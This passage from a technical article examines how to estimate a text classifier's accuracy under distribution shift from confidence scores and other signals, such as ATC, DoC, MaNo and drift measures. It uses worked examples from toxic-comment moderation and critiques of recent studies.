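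Garg and colleagues prove that the number of errors stays equal to the number of scores below the threshold in a simplified problem. In this problem, one feature of each input determines its label, and a second, misleading feature usually agrees with the first. The classifier relies partly on the misleading feature. All its errors and low scores come from inputs on which the two features disagree, so both increase in the same proportion when such inputs become more common.

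Sarcasm could have this effect on the comment site. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 validation comments are sarcastic. The classifier misjudges 100 of these and gives 100 a score below 70%, with 40 in both groups. It classifies every non-sarcastic comment correctly, with a score above 70%. If sarcastic comments then rise from 20% to 36% of the traffic, 18% of all predictions will be wrong and 18% of the scores will be below 70%, so the ATC estimate of 82% accuracy would be exactly right.

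The estimate would be wrong if the sarcasm also became subtler. If the classifier misjudged three-quarters of the sarcastic comments but gave them the same scores as before, accuracy would be 73%, but the estimate would still be 82%. Garg and colleagues found a similar failure in their simplified problem, where ATC overestimated accuracy after the clearest examples of each class had disappeared.

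### Accuracy at each level of confidence

Another approach uses validation data to learn how often the classifier is right at each level of confidence. *Not Your Grandfathers Test Set* (2020) describes a simple version that sorts validation scores into bins of equal width and records the accuracy in each bin. It then uses a bin's accuracy as the estimated chance that a new prediction in that bin is right. In initial experiments, this worked as well as more complex models with a separate calibration step.

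If the two groups in the table above are used as bins, accuracy is 60% in the bin below the threshold and 93.3% in the bin above it. The production estimate is 0.18 × 60 + 0.82 × 93.3, or 87.3%. More bins would probably give a lower figure, because with only two, a fall in confidence from, say, 98% to 94% doesn't change the estimate.

Confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE), a method used in monitoring software, works on the same principle. It recalibrates the classifier's probabilities on labelled reference data, then treats the recalibrated probability of each new prediction as the chance that the prediction is right. It can also estimate measures other than accuracy. For example, if the site hides ten comments, each with a recalibrated toxic probability of 80%, it can expect eight to be toxic and two to be harmless.

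Both methods assume that predictions with a given confidence are as accurate as before. Even covariate shift can break this assumption. When sarcastic comments rise to 36% of the traffic, the error rate among predictions with scores of 70% or above rises from 6.7% to 13.2%. This happens because more of the confident predictions now concern sarcastic comments. The comments' correct labels have not changed, and the classifier is as accurate as before on both sarcastic and plain comments.

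### Why the estimates disagree

| Estimator | Estimate | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence, uncorrected | 88% | nothing, but confidence has to match accuracy on the new comments |
| Accuracy in two confidence bins | 87.3% | accuracy at each level of confidence |
| Difference of confidences | 84% | overconfidence, in points |
| ATC | 82% | the balance between right predictions below the threshold and wrong ones above it |

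Average confidence and DoC always differ by the overconfidence on the validation data, here 4 points.

The gap between the DoC and ATC estimates depends on where the scores have moved. If the scores below 70% average 60% in both periods, the remaining scores must have averaged 97.8% in validation and 94.1% in production. About half of the 6-point fall in average confidence then comes from the extra 8% of comments below the threshold, and the other half from lower scores among the comments above it. ATC counts each extra comment below the threshold as a full error, which gives 8 points, and does not count the decline above it. A comment whose score drops from 71% to 69% therefore adds a full error, while one that drops from 99% to 75% adds none.

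ATC and the binned estimate cannot both be right here. Let $a$ be the error rate below the threshold and $b$ the error rate above it. If both rates stay the same and the share of scores below the threshold grows by $\delta$, the overall error rate grows by

$$\delta\,(a - b) = 0.08 \times (0.40 - 0.067) \approx 0.027$$

ATC predicts that error will increase by $\delta$, or 8 points. If accuracy at each level of confidence has not changed, this overstates the increase unless every prediction below the threshold is wrong and every one above it is right. But Garg and colleagues note that deep models calibrated on their original data are seldom calibrated on a new domain. If a shift also makes the classifier more overconfident, the true increase is larger and ATC's estimate is closer to it, which may partly explain ATC's good results.

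The scores cannot show which assumption holds, and Garg and colleagues prove that no estimator works for every kind of shift without one.

### MaNo

All of these methods can be affected by the softmax, which magnifies errors in the logits because it is exponential. MaNo, the method that Xie and colleagues introduced in 2024, sometimes replaces the softmax with a gentler function. It first averages $-\log p_k$ over every class and every text. This average is large when the classifier almost rules out all classes but one. If it exceeds 5, MaNo uses the ordinary softmax. Otherwise, it replaces $\exp(z)$ with the first three terms of its series:

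$$v(z) = 1 + z + \frac{z^2}{2}$$

For the shop's complaint with the logits (4, 1, 0), the average is 2.4, so MaNo would use this function if the whole batch were like that complaint. The function gives 13, 2.5 and 1. MaNo subtracts the smallest value from all three and divides the results by their sum, which gives 88.9%, 11.1% and 0%. The softmax gave the top class 93.6%. For the other complaint, with the logits (8, 5, 4), MaNo gives the top class 83.6%, so this normalisation also depends on the overall level of the logits.

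MaNo then puts the normalised values $q_{ik}$ for all $N$ texts and $K$ classes into a matrix and computes a matrix norm with $p = 4$:

$$S = \left(\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_{ik}^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The fourth power gives most of the weight to large values, so the score rises as the classifier becomes more certain. With three classes, the score ranges from 0.33, when the classifier gives every class the same probability for every complaint, to 0.76, when it is completely certain of every prediction, so it can't be read as an accuracy. To estimate accuracy from the score, the shop would need to fit a line to the scores and accuracies of several labelled datasets with different shifts.

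The method relies on the low-density separation assumption, that few inputs lie near a good decision boundary, so distance from the boundary can indicate whether a prediction is reliable. Xie and colleagues also assume that errors in the logits are not too large and do not badly disturb the ranking of the classes. The line relating score to accuracy must also hold for the new shift.

Xie and colleagues tested MaNo only on images. They fitted a straight line between each score and accuracy, and measured the fit with $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect fit. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the average $R^2$ was 0.89 for MaNo, 0.49 for ATC and 0.44 for average confidence. On the other three collections with natural shifts, average confidence did better than ATC.

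This does not contradict Garg and colleagues, who found ATC much better than average confidence, because they measured error in points rather than $R^2$. An estimator that is always 10 points too high can have a perfect $R^2$, since the fitted line removes the error. For the same reason, average confidence and DoC have the same $R^2$ on a given classifier. A site without labelled examples of earlier shifts cannot fit the line, so it needs an estimator with a small error in points.

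The cutoff of 5 could also matter for text classifiers with two classes, where the average of $-\log p_k$ is about half the lead between the two logits. MaNo would therefore use the softmax only if the average lead exceeded 10, or a confidence of about 99.995%. A team would have to check on its own data whether that is a sensible point to switch.

### Errors measured on reviews and comments

Elsahar and Gallé (2019) ran one of the first large tests of such estimators on text in *To Annotate or Not?*, before DoC and ATC had their names. They trained a sentiment classifier on reviews from each of 23 sources (21 Amazon product categories, Yelp and IMDB) and tested it on the other 22, which gave 506 shifts in total. They also trained models to label the parts of speech in eight kinds of English text, which gave 56 more. The models were recurrent networks, a type of neural network common before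 models like RoBERTa.

For each shift, they measured the fall in average confidence, with and without temperature scaling, along with several other signals. They fitted a line between each signal and the loss of accuracy on other labelled sources, then used it to predict the loss on the new source. A baseline that always predicted the average loss on those other sources was off by an average of 5.2 points for sentiment and 1.06 points for parts of speech.

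Every signal improved on the baseline, but a second classifier gave better predictions than confidence did, and the best overall. It was trained to tell the original texts from the new ones using the first classifier's internal vectors. The easier the two sets were to separate, the larger the predicted drop in accuracy. The average error was 2.15 points for sentiment and 0.88 points for parts of speech. Using internal vectors should help the method ignore differences that don't matter for the task. For example, the "To:" field identifies a text as a newsgroup post but has little to do with finding names in it.

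Part of the remaining error is sampling noise. Each sentiment test set had only 1,000 reviews, and at 90% accuracy, a measurement on that many is off by about 0.8 points on average. The method needs labels from several other sources, though Elsahar and Gallé found that three were enough for an acceptable error. The relationship between the signal and the drop in accuracy varied with the source of the training reviews, so a line fitted for one classifier may not work for another.

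Garg and colleagues tested estimators that need no labelled shifts. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to predict the star ratings of Amazon reviews and to detect toxic comments. For the ratings task, they used reviews by new reviewers as the shifted data. For the toxicity task, they formed 18 test sets according to whether a comment mentioned a particular group, such as women, Muslims or Black people. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

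| Estimator | Amazon reviews | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 8.01 | 16.76 |
| Average confidence, after temperature scaling | 2.38 | 11.03 |
| Difference of confidences | 2.40 | 13.31 |
| Difference of confidences, after temperature scaling | 2.28 | 10.99 |
| ATC, after temperature scaling | 1.62 | 7.14 |

On the Amazon reviews, temperature scaling and DoC each removed most of the error in the accuracy estimates by correcting for overconfidence. ATC improved on the best of the other methods by less than a point. On the toxic comments, DoC's estimates were still off by 11 to 13 points, so the classifier's overconfidence must have varied a lot between groups.

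ATC did best on both text tasks, but its lead was smaller than on most of the image datasets. Garg and colleagues describe ATC as two to four times more accurate than earlier methods across all their tests. On these two tasks it was about 1.4 and 1.5 times more accurate than the next best method. Its errors on images were also large when familiar classes contained new kinds of members, reaching 18 points on one set of man-made objects. A new form of abuse on the comment site would be a similar change.

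An average error of 7 points is too large for many decisions about a comment site. If the estimate is 82%, the true accuracy could easily be 75% or 89%, and 89% is close to the validation accuracy of 90%. The study also did not compare the estimators with simply assuming that accuracy had not changed, so its results do not show how much better the estimators were than that assumption.

### Predicting accuracy from wording

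Chang, Halder and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift*, did include that guess as a baseline. They estimated accuracy from the language of the new texts instead of the classifier's confidence, using three measures:

- Vocabulary drift measures how rare a text's content words, such as nouns and verbs, are in the training data.
- Structural drift measures how unusual its sequence of parts of speech is.
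- Semantic drift measures how far its words have changed meaning, as when "sick" starts to mean "very good".

For a text with $m$ content words $w_1, \dots, w_m$, vocabulary drift is

$$-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log P_{\text{train}}(w_j)$$

where $P_{\text{train}}(w_j)$ is the word's share of all content words in the training data. Structural drift applies the same idea to parts of speech, each predicted from the four before it. For semantic drift, the team compared RoBERTa's internal vectors for the same word in the new text and in the training data.

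A logistic regression turned the three values into a probability that the classifier would label the text correctly. The team fitted it on labelled texts from the classifier's own domain, so it needed no labels from other domains. They then averaged these probabilities over a new dataset to estimate the classifier's accuracy on it.

The tests used RoBERTa classifiers for Amazon reviews from 43 product categories, Amazon reviews from 2001 to 2015, and MNLI sentence pairs from different sources. The errors below are root mean square errors, which give extra weight to large misses. Each is shown as a percentage of the error from assuming that accuracy had not changed.

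| Signal | Product categories | Later years | MNLI sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary, structural and semantic drift | 52.4% | 84.8% | 81.0% |
| Best earlier single measure that did not use the fine-tuned model | 71.4% | 91.8% | 96.8% |
| Distance between fine-tuned embeddings | 81.9% | 236.7% | 141.9% |

Compared with the best earlier measures in the second row, the three drift measures reduced the error by 27%, 8% and 16%, or 16.8% on average. These gains are small in absolute terms because the shifts barely lowered accuracy, by an average of 1.0 points across product categories, 0.2 across years and 1.8 across MNLI sources. Based on those averages and their spread, the no-change guess was off by roughly 1.5, 0.6 and 3.4 points. The new measures would have reduced that to about 0.8, 0.5 and 2.8 points. They may not do as well on a shift that lowers accuracy by 10 points.

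Chang and colleagues found that a signal can rank texts well and still give a poor estimate of accuracy. On texts from new domains, embedding distance separated right predictions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 68–83%, compared with 53–60% for the three drift measures. Yet on two of the three collections, accuracy estimates based on embedding distance were worse than assuming that accuracy had not changed. The study did not test softmax confidence, so it does not show whether wording predicts accuracy better than confidence does.

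The accuracy of one classifier trained on telephone conversations fell from 87.9% to 84.1% when it was tested on fiction. The estimate from embedding distances was off by 7.2 points, and the one from the drift measures by 0.9 points. Fine-tuning seems to preserve the ranking of texts by distance, but a given distance no longer corresponds to the same error rate in a new domain. A high AUROC for confidence is therefore not enough to show that confidence can estimate accuracy.

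### Confidence estimates for large language models

The calibration errors that Saeed and colleagues reported in 2026 roughly indicate how well the simplest estimators would work on recent language models. The gap between average confidence and accuracy cannot exceed the expected calibration error on the same texts, and equals it if the model is overconfident in every bin.

Their larger Qwen model, without fine-tuning, was right 60.2% of the time on the financial news from Twitter. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence there would have been about 98%, far above its accuracy. The DoC estimate would have been 89.3%, still 29 points too high. Under the same assumption, average confidence was 99.5% on familiar tasks and only 1.8 points lower on the Twitter news, and DoC subtracts that drop from the model's 91.1% accuracy on familiar tasks.

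After fine-tuning and temperature scaling, average confidence would have differed from accuracy by at most 7.8 points on average across the nine shifted test sets, and by at most 16.7 points on the Twitter news. Some of these sets were new tasks, which is a bigger change than most classifiers face.

### When to ask for labels

An estimate can also become less reliable the longer a team goes without labels. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) infers the likely labels of new inputs by linking them back to earlier labelled ones. According to the paper, the error of such an estimate might grow in proportion to time. The method therefore also calculates the estimate's uncertainty, which can arise, for example, when an input is linked to others with conflicting labels. When the uncertainty passes a threshold, the method requests correct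 labels for the inputs that contribute most to it.

A few labelled examples can estimate accuracy about as well as these methods. *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples* (Singhal, Forristal and colleagues, 2023) found that accuracy on a handful of labelled examples is a surprisingly strong baseline, particularly when developers know little about the shift. If true accuracy is 85%, an estimate from 16 randomly sampled, correctly labelled comments is off by about 7 points on average, roughly the same as ATC's error on toxic comments. Matching ATC's error of 1.6 points on the Amazon reviews would take about 500 labels if accuracy there were 70%.

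## Why can accuracy fall while confidence hardly moves?

A monitor has only a classifier's outputs, but accuracy also depends on the correct labels. Two streams of comments can therefore produce identical scores but differ widely in accuracy.

Suppose the comment site's classifier scores 1,000 comments in spring, 900 with 95% confidence and 100 with 60%. If it is perfectly calibrated, its accuracy is 91.5%. Over the summer, a harmless nickname turns into a slur. It appears in 200 of the high-confidence comments, as often as before, and the classifier still clears all 200 with 95% confidence.

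| Comments | Confidence | Right in spring | Right in autumn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 without the nickname | 95% | 665 | 665 |
| 200 with the nickname | 95% | 190 | 0 |
| 100 others | 60% | 60 | 60 |
| All 1,000 | 91.5% on average | 915 | 725 |

Accuracy has fallen by 19 points to 72.5%, but every score is the same as in spring. The KS statistic is zero, and the classifier flags as many comments as before. Any accuracy estimate computed from these scores, such as DoC or ATC, is also unchanged. The scores don't even set a lower limit on accuracy, since they would be the same if the classifier were wrong about all 1,000 comments.

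### What unlabelled texts leave open

Garg and colleagues state the problem formally. Let $p_s(x, y)$ be the joint distribution of texts and labels in the validation data, and $p_t(x)$ the distribution of the new texts. The error of a classifier $f$ on the new texts is

$$\text{err}_t(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_t}\bigl[\,1 - p_t(f(x) \mid x)\,\bigr]$$

Unlabelled texts provide $p_t(x)$, and running the classifier on them provides $f(x)$. Accuracy also depends on $p_t(y \mid x)$, the chance of each label for a given text, which neither provides. Garg and colleagues prove that, if $f$ can be any classifier, its accuracy is identifiable if and only if the known distributions and the assumptions about the shift leave just one possible $p_t(y \mid x)$.

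The formula gives the error if only one version of $p_t(y \mid x)$ is possible. If two versions fit, they give different labels to some texts, and a classifier that matches one version on those texts will have a different accuracy under the other. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard in general as finding the best possible classifier, which picks the most probable label under $p_t(y \mid x)$.

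The proof assumes complete knowledge of $p_s(x, y)$ and $p_t(x)$, which is far more than any monitor has. Larger windows, perplexity and embeddings can all help a team learn more about the distribution of the new texts, but even knowing that distribution exactly would not give the team the texts' labels.

An assumption about the shift can fill the gap. Under covariate shift, each text keeps its old label probabilities, so the team can reweight the errors on its validation data:

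$$\text{err}_t(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim p_s}\!\left[\frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)}\,\mathbb{1}[f(x) \neq y]\right]$$

If comments about elections have become three times as common, each validation error on such a comment counts three times. This works only if every kind of new text could also have occurred in the validation data. For example, the old data gives no label probabilities for a slang word coined last week. Under label shift, each error is instead weighted by the new proportion of its true class divided by the old one.

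Garg and colleagues give an example in which each class follows its own bell curve and only the mixture of the two curves changes. The same unlabelled data fit both assumptions, but the assumptions can imply different errors. The circus and campaign example is a simpler case of the same problem.

### When the correct labels change

Concept drift is the clearest example of what confidence scores miss, because it can change the correct labels without changing the texts or their scores. A site knows when it rewrites its rules, but it may not notice its moderators gradually becoming stricter under the same written rules.

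A change in a word's meaning is often easier to detect, because a word with a new sense usually appears alongside different words. If the nickname starts to appear next to threats, perplexity or the measure of semantic drift described earlier may change. The classifier's confidence may stay the same, because if it was trained before the change, it may still treat the nickname as a sign of a friendly comment.

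### Shortcuts

Confident errors can also increase when the correct labels haven't changed. A common cause is a shortcut, a feature that usually appears with a label in the training data but doesn't determine it.

A well-studied example comes from natural language inference, where a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, use the sentence "The authors in front of the senators contacted the artists". This does not imply that the senators contacted the artists, even though it contains those words in that order. A classifier that treats such overlap as a sign of entailment will get this pair wrong.

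The HANS test set contains many pairs of this kind. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), the language model BERT scored 84% on MNLI, its training task. On HANS, it classified 95–99% of the pairs correctly when entailment was the right answer, and 4–16% when it was not. Adding examples of all 30 HANS constructions to the training data raised its accuracy on HANS to 100%. When the added examples left out certain constructions, BERT still failed on those, with an accuracy of 8% on one and 0% on another.

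A shortcut can make confidence misleading because it reflects how reliable the cue was in training. Let $c$ be the cue, such as word overlap, and $r$ the rest of the text. Then

$$p(y \mid c) = \sum_r p(y \mid c, r)\, p(r \mid c)$$

A classifier may rely only on a cue, $c$, and ignore the rest of the text, $r$. The cue may then start to appear in different kinds of text, which changes $p(r \mid c)$, while the correct label for each complete text, $p(y \mid c, r)$, stays the same. To a human reader this is covariate shift, but it has the same effect on the classifier as concept drift, because the same cue now goes with a different mix of labels.

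*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) measured accuracy and confidence on recent models that return probabilities for a list of options instead of writing text. Delaunay tested the smallest, Tev1-0.8B, which has 0.8 billion parameters, on 300 pairs from e-SNLI (a version of SNLI) and 300 from HANS.

| | e-SNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.3% | 66.3% |
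| Average confidence | 84.8% | 87.6% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.037 | 0.213 |
| AUROC of confidence for separating right answers from wrong ones | 84.3% | 67.7% |

Accuracy was 20 points lower on HANS than on e-SNLI, while average confidence was almost 3 points higher. A DoC estimate based on the e-SNLI results would have put accuracy on HANS at 89.1%, nearly 23 points too high. Confidence was also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on HANS, so discarding the least confident answers would have helped less than on e-SNLI.

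Confidence may have risen partly because HANS has two labels and e-SNLI has three, which raises the lowest possible confidence from 33% to 50%. Each accuracy was measured on 300 pairs, so its margin of error is about 4 to 5 points, far less than the 20-point fall. Delaunay's four larger models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, reached 89.3–94.0% accuracy on HANS, with calibration errors of 0.030–0.087. But HANS has been public since 2019, so newer models may have trained on it or on similar pairs.

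Yuan and colleagues tested other shortcuts on language models from 2023. Adding an irrelevant truth such as "and green is not red" to the second sentence did not change the correct label, but GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. With worked examples and a request for step-by-step reasoning, its accuracy fell less, from 83.0% to 67.3%. When asked to state their confidence as a percentage, the models generally gave figures far above their accuracy. The models wrote these percentages in their answers, so they are weaker evidence about softmax confidence.

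A poor result on HANS doesn't prove that a classifier uses the overlap shortcut. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) compared pairs from HANS with pairs from MNLI that also shared most of their words. When the correct answer was non-entailment, models were 56.2% accurate on the HANS pairs and 93.6% accurate on the MNLI pairs. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as the passive voice, so some errors may come from unfamiliar grammar, which, like the shortcut, can make a model confidently wrong.

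Ordinary test results also don't reliably show how a classifier will behave under shift. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) reports that 100 copies of BERT fine-tuned on MNLI had similar test scores but generalised very differently. If the comment site retrains its classifier on the same data, the new version could match the old one on validation comments but fail on different kinds of new comments than the old one does.

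### Good calibration does not rule out shortcuts

A classifier that relies on a shortcut can be well calibrated as long as the shortcut works at its usual rate. In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz (2024) fine-tuned five language models on eight classification tasks and counted the predictions that relied on shortcuts. They treated a prediction as relying on a shortcut if any of the three words that contributed most to it was among the 5% of words most closely associated with the predicted label.

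On AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, all five models had a calibration error of 0.01, and 92–97% of their predictions met this definition of a shortcut. In one wrong prediction, an article on relations between the United States and "oil-rich" Venezuela was classified as business instead of world news.

The definition is broad. It would also count "awesome" in a positive review, which is sound evidence, so the percentages overstate how many predictions would fail on new data. They do show that a classifier can have a low calibration error while relying heavily on a few words.

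Bihani and Rayz go further and conclude that better-calibrated models tend to use more shortcuts. This conclusion is less certain because some of their calibration errors look implausible. On SST-2, which has two classes, the models had calibration errors of 0.44–0.47 despite F1 scores of 90–95%. F1 is close to accuracy on balanced data, and a classifier that is right 95% of the time cannot be overconfident by more than 5 points on average. The high errors would make sense if the calculation had used the probability of "positive" as the confidence even for reviews the model classified as negative. A review with a 1% probability of being positive would then count as a prediction made with 1% confidence.

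### When shortcut errors leave a trace

A classifier may rely on a shortcut and still have learned something about the real task. Suppose the shortcut contributes 3 to the lead of one logit over the other, and genuine evidence contributes 1. When they agree, the lead is 4 and confidence is 98%. When they conflict, the class favored by the shortcut leads by only 2, so the prediction is wrong and confidence falls to 88%. A monitor might detect this drop if such conflicts become common.

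If the classifier gives no weight to the genuine feature, the lead is 3 in both cases and confidence is always 95%. Accuracy can then fall without any change in the scores. Garg and colleagues prove that ATC works in a simplified problem, but they assume there that the classifier gives at least some weight to the genuine feature.

### Far from the decision boundary

Confidence can also be high on texts far outside the training data. Because logits are weighted sums of the embedding's values, the gap between one class's logit and the others keeps growing as an embedding moves away from the decision boundary. Confidence therefore approaches 100%, even if the training data included no labelled texts in that region.

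Suppose the comment site's classifier starts with a lead of −2 for "toxic" and adds 1 for each violent word. Four such words give a lead of 2 and an 88% probability of "toxic". Assume that no training comment contained more than four, and that 88% of those with four were toxic. A gamer now describes a match with eight violent words. The weighted sum extends the old pattern to this new kind of comment, so the lead rises to 6 and the probability to 99.8%, although nothing in the training data supports this increase.

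Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier, which was 91% confident on random noise, may have failed for a similar reason. Confidence monitors are especially likely to miss such errors if the classifier is already nearly 100% confident on many familiar texts. Logits have no upper limit, so the energy score or the maximum logit can still show that a text is extreme.

### Losses in a small group

Sometimes confidence falls only in a group too small to change the window's average much. Suppose 3% of the site's comments come from a community whose slang has changed. The classifier's accuracy on these comments falls from 90% to 50%, and its average confidence on them falls from 95% to 75%. Across all comments, accuracy drops by only 1.2 points and average confidence by 0.6 points.

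A KS test on the whole stream has the same problem. The group makes up 3% of the comments, so it can move the KS statistic by at most 0.03. Even with a shift that large, the site would need about 4,100 scores in each window before it could expect a single test at the 5% level to raise an alarm.

Testing the community's comments separately would make the change much easier to detect. With a large reference sample, the KS threshold for 15 comments is about 0.35, and a fall in confidence from around 95% to around 75% could easily produce a KS statistic above that. But the site would first have to identify the community's comments, and the test would fail if the classifier stayed confident while misjudging them.

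### A collapse after simulated model updates

Some classifiers consist of a large language model that turns each text into an embedding and a small classifier trained on those embeddings. If a team updates the language model but keeps the small classifier, the embeddings may no longer mean what they did in training. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues simulated this in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (March 2026) by adding noise to embeddings.

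The experiment used 10,000 reader comments from Civil Comments, half of them toxic, and embeddings from two Qwen language models, with each embedding scaled to length one. A logistic regression trained on 7,000 comments ranked toxic test comments above non-toxic ones with an AUROC of 85–90%. Noise of $\sigma = 0.028$ reduced the AUROC to 49.75%, no better than guessing, while noise below $\sigma = 0.01$ reduced it by less than 5%.

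In the main example, accuracy fell to 51.7%, but average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%. Among the errors, 72% had confidence above 80%. Sahoo and colleagues also report that these confident errors made up 38.4% of all test comments, but their other figures give 34.8% (72% of the 48.3% that were wrong).

One explanation for the high confidence is the way noise affects the logits. Suppose that for a toxic comment, the correct class's logit is 2 higher than the other class's, which gives 88% confidence. If noise reduces this lead by 5, it becomes −3, and the classifier is 95% confident in the wrong class. Large enough noise can change the predicted class of many comments without bringing their leads close to zero.

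Sahoo and colleagues conclude that monitoring average confidence will not reliably detect such a failure. A monitor that compares distributions probably would. With two classes, confidence lies between 0.5 and 1, so the difference between two averages $\mu$ limits how small the KS statistic $D$ can be:

$$|\mu_{\text{new}} - \mu_{\text{ref}}| = \left|\int_{0.5}^{1} \bigl(F_{\text{new}}(c) - F_{\text{ref}}(c)\bigr)\,dc\right| \le 0.5\,D$$

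If average confidence falls by 0.12, $D$ must therefore be at least 0.24, which is enough to trigger an alarm in a single test at the 5% level even with only 100 scores in each window. The test might miss the change only with a stricter threshold, such as the 0.292 that Leong calibrated for repeated checks.

The scores understate how bad the failure is. The paper gives the initial calibration error as 1.2% in one place and 6.1% in another. Even if the larger figure is right, accuracy must have started at about 79% or more, because accuracy and average confidence cannot differ by more than the calibration error. DoC would subtract 12 points and estimate accuracy of at least 67%. Actual accuracy was 51.7%, on data where guessing gives 50%. A team would probably receive an alarm, but it could easily conclude that the classifier had only weakened somewhat.

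### How large was the simulated drift?

Sahoo and colleagues describe noise of $\sigma = 0.02$ as 2% of an embedding's length, or a turn of about 1°. Their formula for Gaussian noise implies a much larger change. It adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of 896 coordinates separately, so the whole noise vector has a length of about

$$0.02 \times \sqrt{896} \approx 0.60$$

In so many dimensions, random noise is nearly at right angles to the embedding, so noise of length 0.60 turns a vector of length one by about $\arctan(0.60)$, or 31°. The noise that reduced the AUROC to 49.75% turns it by about 40°. By the same calculation, turns of up to 17° had little effect on the classifier's performance, so the experiment does not support the claim that a 1° change is enough to break a classifier.

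The 1° figure does fit another kind of drift in the study, which adds the same vector of length $\sigma$ to every embedding. But that should shift all the logits by nearly the same amount and leave the ranking of comments almost unchanged. Accuracy could still fall to 50% if the shift pushed every comment into one class, but the AUROC should stay close to its original value. Sahoo and colleagues instead report AUROCs of roughly 46–52% for all kinds of drift at the largest magnitude, which their formulas do not explain.

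Their theoretical argument also predicts less damage than they found. At $\sigma = 0.02$, they calculate a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.79 and say that classification falls to chance when the ratio is below about 3. The ratio uses squared values, so the signal is about 1.7 ($\sqrt{2.79}$) times the standard deviation of the noise. Noise of that size would change the predicted class of a typical comment about 5% of the time.

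The way Sahoo and colleagues scale the embeddings may account for some of the difference. Before classification, they divide each coordinate by its standard deviation in the training data. If the original embeddings lie close together, these standard deviations are small, and dividing by them makes the noise large compared with the differences between comments.

They also report that instruction tuning makes embeddings harder to classify, but the tuned model had 4 billion parameters and the untuned one 0.6 billion, so the difference could come from size or from tuning. They acknowledge that their noise may not resemble a real update, and they list the size of real drift as an open question. The study gives a good reason to test a classifier after every update of its underlying model, but it doesn't show how often real updates cause a collapse.

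### Missed toxic comments in *DriftGuard*

Xin and colleagues used real comments. They trained a small language model on earlier Civil Comments and tested it on 6,500 comments from 2017. They also trained a classifier on Jigsaw, another collection of toxic comments, and tested it on DynaHate, which contains hate speech that people wrote to expose weaknesses in classifiers. The table shows how each signal changed from the reference data to the new data. The distance in wording has only one value because it compares the two datasets directly.

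| Signal | Later Civil Comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|
| Average entropy | +0.0065 | +0.2188 |
| Average toxic probability | −0.0007 | +0.1409 |
| Share of comments flagged as toxic | −0.0011 | +0.1653 |
| Distance in wording | 0.0775 | 0.2796 |
| Missed toxic comments, as a share of all comments | +0.0123 | +0.1311 |

On DynaHate, the change in entropy was seven times its alarm threshold of 0.03, and the toxic probability and the flagged share also triggered alarms. The distance in wording stayed just below its threshold of 0.30. On the later Civil Comments, none of these four signals passed its threshold, though missed toxic comments rose by 1.23 percentage points. That rise triggered an alarm only because the experiment had the correct labels.

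Two signals based on human annotations also triggered alarms on Civil Comments. The share of comments that attacked an identity group rose by 3.25 points, and the average score for such attacks rose by 0.0313. This may be a change in a small group that disappears in the average. The increases show that attacks became more common, but not that the classifier became worse at recognising them.

The increase in missed comments could itself have two causes. If $\pi$ is the toxic share and $r$ is recall, the share of toxic comments that the classifier catches, then missed comments make up this share of the total:

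$$m = \pi(1-r)$$

So $m$ can rise because recall has fallen or because toxic comments have become more common. It rose from 0.0650 on the reference comments to 0.0773 on the later ones. Recall on the later comments was 84.53%, which implies that half of them were toxic. Xin and colleagues set the classification threshold to reach a recall of at least 85% on the reference data where possible, so recall there could have been above 85%.

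The flagged share fell by 0.11 points, and the later accuracy was 81.5%. From these figures, we can calculate the reference accuracy for any assumed toxic share. The table compares two possibilities with the later data.

| | Toxic share | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, if recall was exactly 85% | 43% | 85.0% | 77.2% |
| Reference, if half the comments were toxic | 50% | 87.0% | 83.9% |
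| Later comments | 50% | 84.5% | 81.5% |

In the first case, recall fell by only half a point, and most of the increase in missed comments came from a larger share of toxic comments. Accuracy rose by about 4 points. In the second, the toxic share stayed the same, recall fell by 2.5 points and accuracy fell by 2.4. Accuracy fell only if more than about 48% of the reference comments were toxic. The number of missed toxic comments therefore rose in the experiment while entropy hardly moved, but accuracy may not have fallen.

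The toxic share is also weak evidence about real traffic, because Xin and colleagues drew up to 5,000 comments for each combination of year and label. This sampling largely determined how many toxic comments each set contained. Site operators who care about the total number of missed insults would still want to know about either cause, though they might respond differently to each.

The results on DynaHate probably reflect both a larger share of toxic texts and lower recall. About 55% of its texts were toxic, and the classifier caught 71% of them. If recall on the reference data was exactly 85%, about 19% of the reference comments were toxic. The larger toxic share would then account for 5.4 points of the 13.1-point rise in missed comments, and lower recall for the other 7.7. Accuracy on DynaHate was 55.7%, barely above the 55.1% that the classifier would have reached by labelling every text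 toxic. The confidence signals did give a clear warning here, but that warning alone could not have shown that the classifier had become almost useless.

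## Do these signals work better on text than on images or tables?

Current evidence does not establish that confidence monitors work best on text, whether that means better than they work on other data or better than rival signals, such as embedding distances, work on text. In the closest thing to a direct comparison, confidence did about as well on images as on text, and on text a simple embedding distance did about as well as confidence.

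### The same detectors on three kinds of data

Studies that run the same detectors on text, images and tables seem to be rare. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) compared 15 detectors on two text datasets, five image datasets and seven tables. Their main classifier was TabPFN, a model for tables that takes labelled examples and new inputs together and predicts labels for the new inputs without any training on the task. Pretrained models first turned each text or image into an embedding, and TabPFN treated the embedding's numbers as table columns.

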